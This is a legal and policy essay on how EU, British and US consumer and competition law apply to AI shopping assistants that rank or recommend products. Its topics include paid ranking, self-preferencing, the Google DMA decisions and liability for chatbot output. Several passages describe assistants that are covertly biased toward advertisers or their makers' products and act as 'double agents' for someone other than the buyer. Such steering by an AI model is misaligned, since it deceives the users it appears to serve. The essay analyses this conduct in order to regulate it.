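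A developer that sells no phones probably does not have to meet these conditions. Check24, a German comparison website, grades insurance policies, and the insurer HUK-Coburg argued that the grades were not an objective comparison. In May 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled that a comparison service is not comparative advertising if the company running it does not compete with the companies it compares. The developer would lose this protection when its assistant compares chatbots, because it sells one of them.

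### Whether the developer is a trader

Advice that falls outside the advertising rules can still break the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading consumers. The directive covers whatever a trader does in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. A trader is anyone acting for business purposes, or on behalf of someone who is. The European Commission's 2021 guidance treats a platform as a trader if, for example, it charges commission or earns money from targeted advertising, so most developers of shopping assistants would qualify.

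An answer about someone else's phone is less certain to be connected closely enough with a sale for the directive to apply. A developer could cite a 2013 European Court of Justice judgment about a free German newspaper that ran sponsored articles without marking them as advertisements. The court held that the directive did not apply to the publisher, because the articles promoted the sponsors' products and not the newspaper. But some assistants, unlike a newspaper, answer a user's request for a product and take the payment. The assistant is also a product itself, so a developer that falsely promises independent rankings misleads consumers about its own service.

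Where the directive applies, it bans false or deceptive information that is likely to change a buyer's decision. If a product feed is out of date and X now costs €549, the assistant's answer is verifiably false. The directive also bans leaving out information the buyer needs, including the commercial purpose of a message when the context doesn't make it obvious.

### Payment for a higher place

Annex I of the directive lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances. Point 11a bans providing search results in response to a consumer's query without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement or any payment made specifically to achieve a higher ranking. A regulator does not have to prove that the payment misled anyone or that the promoted product was bad.

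The payment can be indirect. The 2019 directive that introduced point 11a gives the example of a seller that accepts a higher commission in return for a higher ranking. If most phone makers pay a 10% commission and X's maker pays 15% to come first, the developer must disclose this. The rule does not cover an ordinary listing fee that does not affect the ranking.

Rules on undisclosed paid ranking leave a gap when the developer skews the ranking on its own initiative. Even if all phone makers pay the same percentage commission, the developer may rank expensive phones higher because they earn it more. No seller has paid specifically for a better place, but the buyer's advice is as skewed as if one had. A regulator would have to argue instead that the developer left out information the buyer needed.

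For the rule to apply, a chatbot's answer must also count as a search result. The directive's definition of ranking supports that reading because it covers the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology presents them. A chatbot that recommends a single phone gives that phone all the prominence. The rule fits less well when a user delegates a purchase, since an agent that silently buys a product may never show the user any results.

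Suppose X's maker pays for X to appear in 25% of answers instead of 20%. Four in five of the answers that name X would have named it without the payment, and nobody can tell which ones the payment produced. To comply, the developer would probably have to label X as a paid placement every time it appears. Judging by the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, such labels would not remove most of the bias.

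### Duties to explain the ranking

EU law also requires some companies to explain how they rank products even when sellers don't pay for placement. Under Article 7(4a) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a service that lets consumers search for products from different sellers must disclose the main factors that determine the ranking and their relative importance. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) thinks this duty probably covers recommendations by AI agents, because the directive does not specify a technology. If so, OpenAI would probably have to disclose more, since its help page lists the inputs ChatGPT uses to choose products but not their relative importance.

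But Article 7(4a) exempts online search engines, and the Commission now classifies ChatGPT as one under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The two laws define a search engine in similar terms. OpenAI could therefore argue that the exemption covers ChatGPT, at least when it searches the web.

Search engines have a similar duty under Regulation 2019/1150, which protects businesses that depend on platforms and search engines to reach customers. They must publish the main factors in their rankings and explain how payment can affect the order. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing most of this regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law. The European Parliament and national governments must approve the proposal. If they do and the exemption survives, an assistant that counts as a search engine would have no specific duty under either law to explain an unpaid ranking.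 Point 11a would still apply, because it has no such exemption.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every EU country. According to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new law would keep the substance of the directive, including its list of banned practices. The ban on undisclosed paid ranking would therefore continue.

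Enforcement would change more under the proposal. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, and a directive's rules do not. The proposal would let the Commission investigate widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Parliament and the national governments have not yet taken positions, and the law would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

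The proposal also contains the EU's first consumer rules written for shopping agents. They cover software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effect without human intervention, as Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The software need not use AI, and it is covered even if the user approves every purchase. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, none, or only certain kinds, such as those above a maximum price. Before asking for approval, an agent would have to state basic information, including the price and the seller's identity.

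A chatbot that only calls X the best phone does not seem to fit this definition, but an agent that can also buy the phone does. Dolejš describes an information duty meant to prevent AI agents from becoming "double agents", which serve someone else while appearing to serve the buyer. Busch had argued in July for transparency about any commercial relationship that could influence an agent, and cited European Law Institute model rules that require companies to disclose such conflicts.

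These provisions may not be enough. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the areas where how well the proposal protects consumers still needs to be examined. A general ban on manipulative online interfaces would apply to every business with an online interface, not just to platforms. It would still be debatable whether a persuasive paragraph written by a chatbot is part of the interface or only its content.

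### British law and the CMA's guidance

Britain's conditions for comparative advertising remain nearly identical to the EU's. The main law on misleading claims and omissions is now the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decide that a company has broken consumer law without first going to court.

According to the CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, a business that uses an AI agent with its customers is responsible for what the agent does in the same way as for an employee's conduct, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A phone shop whose chatbot wrongly calls X the best phone under €500 therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming the company that built the model. A business that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover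 and may have to compensate consumers.

The guidance gives an example that closely resembles a general shopping assistant, a deal comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects accurate results and prominent information about how much of the market the agent examined, which data it searched and the limits of its results. The service should also disclose how it ranks deals and any links with suppliers. An assistant that considered only phones from connected retailers would have to tell the user, even if no phone maker had paid for a place.

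The CMA also wants businesses to test agents before launch, have experienced staff review conversations regularly, and correct problems quickly. Staff cannot read every answer from a large chatbot, so in practice they would have to check samples. The guidance is not statutory, but Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers CMA guidance* treats it as a clear sign of how the CMA will enforce the law, with no leniency for agents that are autonomous or technically complex.

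In 2019, under the older law, the CMA obtained commitments from six hotel booking sites, including Expedia and Booking.com, to tell users when the commission a hotel paid had affected its place in the results. Asking the same of an assistant that recommends hotels would be a small step.

### The FTC and paid rankings

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

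The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how the agency applies the law to recommendations. In one example, a website ranks wireless headphones and accepts money from manufacturers for higher places. The FTC regards these rankings as deceptive even if the website never claims to be independent, and the paying manufacturers may be liable too. A notice that the site receives payments from manufacturers would not be enough, because the payments determine the order. If the site earned only referral fees that did not affect the ranking, it could comply by disclosing them clearly.

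When an assistant calls X the best phone, a line under the chat window saying "we may earn money from some links" could be adequate if commissions don't influence the answer, but it would not be if X came first because its maker paid.

The FTC's closest case involved LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU described its rankings as objective and unaffected by payment. In a complaint announced in February 2020, the FTC alleged that lenders could buy higher places and better star ratings. It also alleged that employees, relatives and friends had written most of LendEDU's reviews on Trustpilot. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 and to stop misrepresenting its rankings. The FTC did not have to show which loan was best, since the false claim of objectivity was deceptive in itself.

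OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If that promise were false, the FTC could bring a similar case without having to evaluate any phones.

An FTC rule in force since October 2024 bars a business from misrepresenting that a website or organisation it controls gives independent opinions on a category that includes its own products. The FTC aimed the rule at sham review sites, but the wording could also cover a developer whose assistant recommends the developer's own products and presents its comparison of chatbots as independent. Breaking the rule can lead to civil penalties, which the FTC usually cannot impose for a first violation of section 5 alone.

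### Lawsuits by rival sellers

Only the FTC can enforce section 5, but a rival phone maker can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law that bans false statements of fact about products in "commercial advertising or promotion". The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the claimant doesn't have to compete directly with the defendant, but must have lost sales or reputation because of the false statement. Consumers can't sue under the Lanham Act, though many state laws allow them to sue.

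American courts usually treat an honest ranking as opinion. ZL Technologies, a software company, sued the research firm Gartner over a report that placed it in the weakest category of its market. A federal court in California dismissed the case in 2010 because the placement was an opinion that nobody could prove false. An AI developer could make the same argument if its system called a phone "the best" and the developer had no financial interest in that phone.

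Payment weakens this defence. Ariix, which sells food supplements, sued the publisher of a supplement guide presented as independent, alleging that the guide favoured a competitor that was secretly paying its author. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed, holding that the guide could be commercial speech if the allegations were true. The court considered the statements about the guide's independence and certification standards factual enough to be false, but not the star ratings. A rival of X would therefore find it easier to challenge "we rank without regard to payment" than "X is the best phone".

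The laws differ considerably in who can act against the developer or seller:

| Law | Who can act | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| EU comparative advertising directive | People or organisations with a legitimate interest, such as competitors | An order to stop, without proof of loss or intent |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Authorities, competitors, consumer groups and harmed consumers | An order to stop, fines and, for consumers, compensation or other remedies |
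| British 2024 Act | Mainly the CMA and local trading standards officers | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and compensation |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC | An order to stop and, in some cases, money |
| Lanham Act | Businesses that lost sales or reputation | An order to stop and damages |

Most of these actions depend on someone noticing the problem. The maker of a phone that the assistant never mentions may not know it has lost a sale, and the buyer doesn't know what the answer left out.

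### When "best" needs evidence

Both European and American law allow puffery, meaning exaggerated praise that reasonable buyers do not take literally. A phone maker can usually print "the best phone ever" on a poster without proving it, because buyers know the company is boasting.

Context can turn a word like "better" into a factual claim. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 an American appeals court found that the slogan was puffery by itself but misleading alongside advertisements that compared the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the slogan affected what people bought.

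An assistant's answer looks more like a factual claim than a boast. It responds to a user's request for a comparison with a price limit, reasons and sources. It is also presented as advice, so the user has no obvious reason to discount the praise. Some parts of "X is the best phone under €500" are easy to check, such as whether X costs less than €500. The sentence may also imply that the assistant compared a reasonable range of phones. Only the judgment of quality resembles an opinion, because it depends on how much a buyer cares about cameras or battery life.

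A comparative claim is safest for readers when it states its criteria. They can check a claim such as "Of the 12 phones I compared, X has the highest camera score in these two tests." But specific claims also make the developer easier to sue if they are wrong, which gives it some reason to prefer vague praise. Courts could reduce that incentive by treating "best" from a supposed adviser as a claim that it made a genuine comparison.

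A company must be able to support its factual claims. Under the European Union directive on comparative advertising, a court can require evidence at short notice and treat a claim as inaccurate if the advertiser supplies none. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar rule. American law requires the company to have a reasonable basis before it makes the claim. This requirement is hard to meet for generated text, because the model composes a new claim in seconds and no employee sees it before the user does.

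Good evidence for an answer would be a record, saved with it, of the phones the system considered, their prices at that moment, the criteria and the pages that supported each fact. This record is needed because a model's likelihood of writing a sentence is not evidence that the sentence is true. Many current answers would lack supporting pages, since Chen and Koudas found that the pages ChatGPT cites often don't back up the brands it introduces.

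Inconsistent answers create another problem for the developer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the products in an answer often changed when they repeated a question. For 27% to 40% of questions, whether the answer called anything "best" also changed. A rival could ask for the best phone under €500 a hundred times and show a court that the assistant had named six different phones. The developer might reply that the phones are almost equally good, which would be a reason to call each "one of the best" but would not support a claim that one is better than all the others.

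Developers also warn users that their assistants make mistakes. Such a warning may help a developer defend against a claim over an isolated error, but under consumer law, small print generally does not excuse a misleading main message. The warning would be an even weaker defence if the developer had measured a bias and left it in place.

### Court decisions on AI output

The best-known decisions about false AI output concern customer service and reputation, not product rankings. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had told a grieving passenger he could apply for a discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, because a company must take reasonable care that the information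 on its website is accurate. The CMA's comparison with an employee follows the same reasoning.

That case concerned statements about the company's own service. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court in Germany went further. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had falsely written that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court issued a preliminary order against xAI and treated the statement as the company's own. On this reasoning, the developer of an assistant that invents a defect in a rival's phone could not escape responsibility by blaming the model.

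OpenAI won a comparable case in the US state of Georgia after ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court dismissed Walters's claim, partly because ChatGPT had warned of possible errors and the journalist had not believed the output. A shopper, by contrast, wants to rely on the answer and may buy within minutes.

The dispute closest to a product comparison involves Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. It sued Google in 2025 after AI Overviews displayed a statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. Wolf River denies there was such a lawsuit and says customers cancelled contracts after reading the statement. The company is suing for defamation, but the alleged loss is the kind a seller would suffer if an AI assistant wrongly warned buyers away from the seller's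 phone.

American developers may also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that others provide. The defence is stronger when an assistant quotes a seller's false claim than when it composes a new one, because a developer whose system composes a claim has helped to create it.

The FTC has become more cautious about holding AI developers responsible for what users do with AI output. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed product reviews with no basis in the user's experience. In December 2025 it set aside its order in the case, concluding that the complaint had not established a violation. But Rytr only supplied the tool, so the reversal does not protect a developer that sells places in its own assistant's answers.

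Amazon has sued Perplexity, arguing that Perplexity's shopping agent broke Amazon's terms of use by finding and buying goods for customers. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* notes that an appeals court paused an injunction against the agent in March 2026, which let it continue operating on Amazon during the litigation. The case concerns access, so its outcome may determine which shops an agent can compare, but not whether its comparisons have to be accurate.

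### What ChatGPT's designation adds

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms and search engines. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the figure declared for ChatGPT was more than three times that. The additional duties that come with designation apply from January 2027.

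The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection, and to undergo independent audits. It does not make it illegal to name the wrong phone as the best, and one false answer about X would hardly count as a systemic risk. But a consistent preference for advertisers across millions of answers might, and OpenAI would then have to look for it without waiting for a complaint.

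The duties may not cover every recommendation. The 159.1 million users are those of ChatGPT's search function, but the model can also recommend a phone from memory. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say it is unresolved whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They argue that the chat function may already count as a "related system", which OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. If it does not, the same sentence about X could receive different scrutiny depending on whether ChatGPT had searched the web.

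In July, before the Commission made the designation, Busch was unsure whether Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act reach AI agents, which depended on whether an agent counts as an online platform. The designation settles part of this question, because Article 38 also covers very large search engines. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user. Article 27, which requires an explanation of how recommendations work, still covers only platforms.

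OpenAI will also have to publish a searchable archive of the ads it shows in the EU, including who paid for each ad and when it ran. The archive won't list unpaid recommendations, but it could help outsiders test them. If X's maker advertised from March to May, researchers could compare how often ChatGPT recommended X before, during and after the campaign. They would have to allow for other causes, such as a price cut in the same months.

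Researchers vetted by the authorities can also request internal data for studies of systemic risks, and other researchers can use whatever data is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using the right to request internal data to study whether Google's AI Overviews take visitors away from news sites. Vetted researchers could similarly ask OpenAI for the internal tests that show whether advertising revenue affects which phone ChatGPT recommends.

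## Competition law on self-preferencing

A ranking that does not mislead buyers can still be unfair to sellers. Suppose Google's search page puts Google's own hotel search above Booking.com and labels it clearly. The label does not mislead travellers, but Booking.com loses customers because Google owns the page. Competition law deals with this unfairness to sellers. Regulators first faced it long before search engines existed, in the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights.

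### Airline reservation systems

In the 1970s American Airlines and United Airlines began installing their reservation systems, Sabre and Apollo, in travel agencies. Each system sold tickets for many airlines but listed its owner's flights first, and agents booked most flights from the first screen. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building Sabre.

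In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, banned airline-owned reservation systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights. The owners had to apply the same criteria to every airline, but they could still choose the criteria. An airline with a large hub could, for example, rank connections that stayed with one airline above those that required a change. The EU adopted its own code in 1989, which gave the owners less choice. Unless the customer asked for something else, the main display had to list non-stop flights first, then other direct flights, then connections.

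Ordinary competition law helped the rivals less. Several airlines sued American and United over their control of the reservation systems. An appeals court rejected the claims in 1991 because neither company could use its system to eliminate competition in air travel.

The US Department of Transportation let the display rules lapse in 2004. By then American airlines had sold their stakes in the reservation systems, and travellers could book online. A system without an airline owner has no flights of its own to favour, though it can still sell airlines a better place in its displays. In 2016 the department adopted a narrower rule that allowed bias if the system disclosed it, instead of requiring equal treatment.

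Neutral ranking was practical for flights because they can be sorted by facts such as departure time and duration. Hotels and headphones have no comparable natural order, so later regulators have mostly compared how a platform treats its own services with how it treats everyone else's.

### What the Commission had to prove about Google Shopping

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service, Google Shopping, in search results. Such services collect offers from many online shops. The Commission relied on the EU's general ban on abusing a dominant position, and proving a breach of that ban requires much more than showing that a page is biased.

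The Commission first had to define the market as general internet search and show that Google dominated it in 13 countries. It then had to show that Google had done more than offer a better product. Google displayed its own service in a box with pictures at or near the top of the page, while its algorithms demoted rival services so far that even the highest-ranked one appeared on page four on average. Google did not apply those algorithms to its own service. *Coping with Undesirable Effects of DMA Implementation* (Franck and Hartl, 2025) points out that the finding of abuse rested on this combination of promotion and demotion.

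The Commission also had to show that the conduct could harm competition. After demotions, visits to some rivals fell by 85% in Britain and by up to 92% in Germany, and no other source could replace the lost visits.

The European Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024, but it did not rule that a dominant company always breaks the law by favouring its own products. It found Google's conduct abusive because of the circumstances, including how much comparison services depended on visitors from Google. A future case would therefore need its own evidence. The Google case took almost 14 years from the start of the investigation to the judgment, and private claims continue. In July 2026 a Stockholm court awarded damages to the payments company Klarna for harm to comparison shopping, according to PPC Land.

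### The Digital Markets Act and the 2026 decision

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) removes the need for much of this proof by directly banning self-preferencing by gatekeepers, the large platforms that the Commission designates. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not rank its own services and products more favourably than similar ones from third parties. It must also apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. The ban has applied to Google Search since 7 March 2024.

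On 23 July 2026, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google had been breaking the ban ever since, and fined it €460 million. PPC Land's account of the 153-page decision lists nine services that Google favoured: product comparison, flight search, train search, lodging search, local place search, Google Maps, translation, sports information and games.

The Commission applied a three-part test. First, Google must offer a service distinct from its search engine or additional to it. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Google's hotel unit goes further, because someone looking for a hotel in Hamburg can filter hotels, compare prices on a map and move towards a booking without leaving the page.

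A unit can also count as distinct because its content comes from somewhere other than a web search. Google fills its sports box mainly with data licensed from a particular group of companies, and its programmers wrote the solitaire game that appears when someone searches for solitaire.

Second, third parties must offer similar services that also appear in the results. Google argued that two services are similar only if users treat them as substitutes, which is the test competition authorities use to define a market. The Commission rejected this argument and compared the tasks the services perform. A hotel comparison site can therefore be similar to Google's hotel unit even if few travellers would switch between them.

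The third condition for a breach is that Google treats its own service more favourably than rivals' services. The Commission interprets ranking as every form of relative prominence, including how often a service appears, how much information it shows, whether it has pictures and what users can do with it. A comparison site could therefore hold the first ordinary link on the page and still rank below a Google unit that has a map and live prices. Google also can't satisfy the rule by requiring rivals, without good reason, to become its business partners in order to get equal prominence, since that turns them into suppliers of Google's service.

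The test doesn't require proof of harm. Google objected that the Commission had no evidence of damage to rival services, suppliers or users. The Commission replied that the DMA applies whatever the effects on a market, and that the gatekeeper has to demonstrate that its measures work. The test also doesn't require a comparison of quality, so the Commission didn't have to establish whether Google's hotel search was better or worse than Booking.com's. Commissioner Teresa Ribera did say that the best products "should succeed because they're better" in the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which also announced a separate fine over Google's app store.

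Google's main defence, on the first part of the test, was that a map of hotels is simply a modern search result, because the DMA defines search results as information in any format. It added that search engines need data feeds because crawling the web misses fresh prices, and that only evidence about users could show whether they consider the unit a separate service. The Commission accepted that results can take any format but judged each unit by what it lets users do. Google's argument has some merit, since a list of links without prices answers a question about hotel prices poorly. But its reading would remove most of the ban's effect, because Google could describe almost any service embedded in the page as a search result.

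The fine was small, at about 0.13% of the 2025 turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, although the law allows up to 10%. The Commission took into account that this was among its first decisions under the DMA. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €49 million, for each day Google fails to comply after a 60-day deadline, and ten days at the maximum rate would cost more than the fine.

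Google said in July that it was considering an appeal. An appeal would not suspend its duty to change its search results. In September, Google confirmed appeals against two other orders under the DMA, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. One requires Google to open Android to rival AI services, and the other requires it to share search data with competitors.

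### What equal prominence costs

The decision lets Google choose the remedy. Google can give similar services the same prominence as its own, or remove that prominence from its own. On 8 September 2026, Google introduced a new search layout in Europe. According to Foo's *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*, one specialised search service, such as Expedia or Booking.com, appears at the top, followed by two more with fewer details. Individual hotels, airlines or restaurants appear below them, without real-time prices.

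Google called this the largest reduction in quality in the 29-year history of its search engine. It said that users had to retype queries to find what they wanted, and that earlier changes under the DMA had cut free, direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. Stanciuc (2026) objects in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that every figure behind the warning comes from Google.

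PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026) cites research by Mirai, which sells technology to hotels. Mirai found that hotels in countries covered by the DMA had 30% fewer clicks and 36% fewer direct bookings than hotels in other markets. The article also cites a survey of 5,000 European consumers that Google submitted to the Commission. In that survey, 60% said they had to search for longer than before the DMA.

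These figures measure the effects of the design Google chose. Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer who specialises in DMA cases, argues that the law never required Google to remove direct links to hotels or push them down the page. In his view, Google did this to set hotels against intermediaries and then blamed the law.

In an earlier test, in November 2024, Google replaced its hotel features with plain links in Germany, Belgium and Estonia. According to Google's results, which Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reproduces, users were less satisfied and took longer to find a hotel, and hotels lost more than 10% of their traffic, while traffic to intermediary sites hardly changed. If these results are right, removing the features harmed users and hotels without helping rival services, which is an argument for opening the features to rivals instead.

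Opening them would not end the conflict with hotels, because a comparison site that moves to the top of the page takes space from someone else. Franck and Hartl explain that Google's old map led to a separate Google Hotels page, where hotels' own websites were easy to find and received a lot of free traffic. Booking.com, one of the likely winners from the change, is itself a gatekeeper. Of the four most important hotel comparison sites, Google owns one, Expedia's group owns Trivago and Booking's group owns Kayak, so only Tripadvisor is independent of all three.

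A rule against one gatekeeper can thus strengthen another. Franck and Hartl still conclude that the Commission must enforce the ban in full and deal with Booking.com through competition law and other rules, because the DMA deliberately avoids weighing gains and losses case by case. Avoiding that weighing makes the ban quicker to enforce, but travellers and small hotels are worse off if the other rules come late.

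Search Engine Roundtable also finds Google's measure of quality inconsistent. Google counts lost visits to hotel websites and repeated searches as signs of a worse product, but its own AI Overviews and AI Mode also send fewer visitors to websites and lead people to search more.

### An assistant that gives one answer

The 2026 decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google has proposed how to apply the decision's principles to them, and the European Commission says talks will continue but has given no timetable. PPC Land mentions a Frankfurt judgment that interpreted the idea of a separate product narrowly but left open whether generated summaries are part of a search engine.

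The first part of the Commission's test could well apply to some of these answers. If a user asks AI Mode for a hotel in Hamburg, and it compares three hotels by price and offers to book one, it performs the functions that made the hotel unit a distinct service. An answer based mainly on sellers' data feeds would also meet the sourcing criterion. A paragraph that only summarises web pages about Hamburg is much harder to separate from search.

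Google could not avoid the ban by giving a single answer, because the DMA's definition of ranking applies even when a service shows only one result. It is much less clear what equal treatment would require in that case. If AI Mode recommends one hotel and offers to book it through Google, a rival booking service could alternate with Google, appear beside it or replace it. Alternating would send some users to a more expensive booking. Showing both would leave part of the choice to the user, which defeats the purpose if the user asked the agent to handle the booking.

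Amazon's marketplace offers a partial precedent. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon selects one offer for the Buy Box, the panel with the main purchase button, and most buyers accept it. In December 2022, Amazon promised the European Commission that it would treat all sellers equally when choosing this offer, and display a second one if it differed enough in price or delivery. An AI assistant could follow the same rule by recommending one hotel booking and adding a second if it is clearly cheaper or easier to cancel. An agent that books by itself could apply the same criteria to every hotel, but it could not show the user a second offer.

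Proving a breach would also become harder. On the search page, the Commission could point to filters and maps that no rival could use. Generated answers may present every product in the same format and still name Google's as the best more often than it deserves. The Commission would then have to separate favouritism from merit, which the 2026 test did not require. It could do so, for instance, with the experiments that found models promoting their makers' products.

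### Developers that are not gatekeepers

Article 6(5) binds a company only if the Commission has designated one of its services, which must be of a type listed in the DMA, such as search engines, marketplaces or virtual assistants. The rules for a designated service also apply to AI features inside it. The ban on self-preferencing should therefore cover Alexa for Shopping when it recommends Amazon's own brand in Amazon's European marketplace, which the Commission designated in 2023.

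The Digital Markets Act (DMA) does not list standalone AI assistants among the services it covers. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre generally sceptical of platform regulation, describes two proposals for covering them. Some scholars want the Commission to investigate whether to add new types of AI service, while others think the existing category of virtual assistants already fits. ChatGPT might also be covered as a search engine, because the Commission already treats its search function as one under the Digital Services Act. That classification doesn't make OpenAI a gatekeeper under the DMA, which has its own designation process and its own financial and user thresholds.

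The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) advises against extending the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) to AI too early. Legislators designed the DMA for large platforms that host other companies' products while selling their own, and that become harder to leave as more people join. ICLE argues that AI models differ because one user gains little when another joins. It also says that data are becoming more abundant and that new companies have raised enormous investments. If Google and the other large platforms could easily have turned their data into dominance in AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would have been less likely to succeed. A regulator that acts now has to guess which business models will survive, and could discourage developers from trying new ones.

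The strongest part of this argument is the evidence that newcomers can build leading models, but it shows less about whether competition helps the sellers that an assistant ranks. A hotel gains nothing from competition between five AI developers if most of its guests use the same assistant out of habit. ICLE also expects new AI companies to become gateways without selling products of their own, but this is becoming less true. OpenAI, for example, now publishes apps through its own platform and handles payments.

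ICLE concedes that delay also has drawbacks, since competition cases often end after a company has entrenched its position, which is why the EU adopted the DMA. In its first review of the law, in 2026, the European Commission decided that the DMA needed no amendment for now. It has instead tried to help new assistants compete. According to its *Alphabet specification proceedings sharing Google Search data*, the search data that Google must share will also benefit AI chatbots with search functions.

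Until the Commission designates it as a gatekeeper, a developer such as OpenAI is subject only to general competition law. That law bans self-preferencing only by dominant companies, and only in circumstances like those in the Google Shopping case. A smaller developer may promote its own products as much as it likes, as long as it doesn't mislead consumers.

### How a skewed ranking can harm competition

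An authority that applies general competition law needs a theory of harm, which explains how a practice damages competition or consumers. Franck and Peitz propose several such theories for recommendation systems. They start from "recommendation power", which a platform has when it shapes what users consider and sellers depend on it to reach those users. An assistant could shape what many users consider and still lack this power if sellers could easily reach those users elsewhere.

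The first group of theories concerns foreclosure, in which a platform weakens competitors by cutting them off from buyers. In the simplest version, an assistant diverts buyers from the sellers whose competition constrains a favoured offer. If Google's assistant stopped naming the one booking service that regularly undercuts Google's partners, the partners could raise their prices.

A platform can also use its recommendations to protect its position as a gateway between customers and sellers. It might give less prominence to a hotel that offers a lower price on its own website, or discourage customers from dealing with the hotel directly. The hotel then has a reason to raise its direct price, and travellers have less reason to leave the platform. If the platform sells no hotel rooms of its own, a ban on self-preferencing would not cover this conduct.

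The second group concerns exploitation, in which the platform takes more from the users and sellers it already has. It may steer users for profit, weaken unpaid results to sell more ads, or use what it knows about users to capture more of the value of each purchase. For example, a traveller who mentions a wedding on Saturday reveals to an assistant that the trip can't be moved.

Self-preferencing can be harmless, because the same ranking can serve different purposes, and a platform can cause the same damage by favouring an outside seller. The EU's ban on self-preferencing therefore does not cover some harmful conduct and may prohibit some harmless conduct.

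To test one of these theories, an authority has to measure how visible each offer is and how much visibility affects what users choose. It then needs a realistic alternative ranking for comparison, and must decide whether to assume that sellers would change their prices in response. It also has to find out why the platform treats offers differently and whether the difference in treatment causes the harm the theory predicts.

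### Britain's fair-ranking requirement

Britain has a regime similar to the DMA, but the CMA writes the rules for each company separately. In October 2025 it designated Google as having strategic market status in general search, which allows it to impose conduct requirements on the company. The CMA adopted one on fair ranking on 17 June 2026, and Google has until 17 December to comply.

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to apply the same objective criteria to its own products and services as to equivalent ones from third parties. It also bars Google from considering whether a website's owner advertises with Google, has another commercial arrangement with it, or refuses to let its AI features use the site's content. This second rule turns a promise of independence from advertisers into a legal duty and protects anyone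 who publishes on the web.

Unlike the EU's decision, the requirement explicitly covers AI Overviews and AI Mode. In other respects it is narrower. It excludes paid results, while the EU's decision also covers Google's product ads. According to the CMA's *Fair ranking CR interpretative notes*, the requirement governs where ordinary results are placed relative to Google's own units, such as maps, but not how those units look. Google could therefore keep photos and filters that no rival has, as long as it placed the unit on the page under the same criteria.

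The CMA (2025) listed Google's treatment of rival specialised search services among the more complex issues that needed further consideration. Measures on this subject were still only a possibility in the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google (2026) maintains that it gives its own products no special treatment.

New features are temporarily exempt from the duty to apply equal criteria. Google wanted the exemption to cover improvements to existing features too, and wanted to be able to extend it beyond six months without the CMA's approval. The CMA limited the exemption to new features and to the shortest time needed to test them, with a maximum of six months unless the CMA approves an extension. Even with that limit, a new shopping feature could favour Google for a whole Christmas season.

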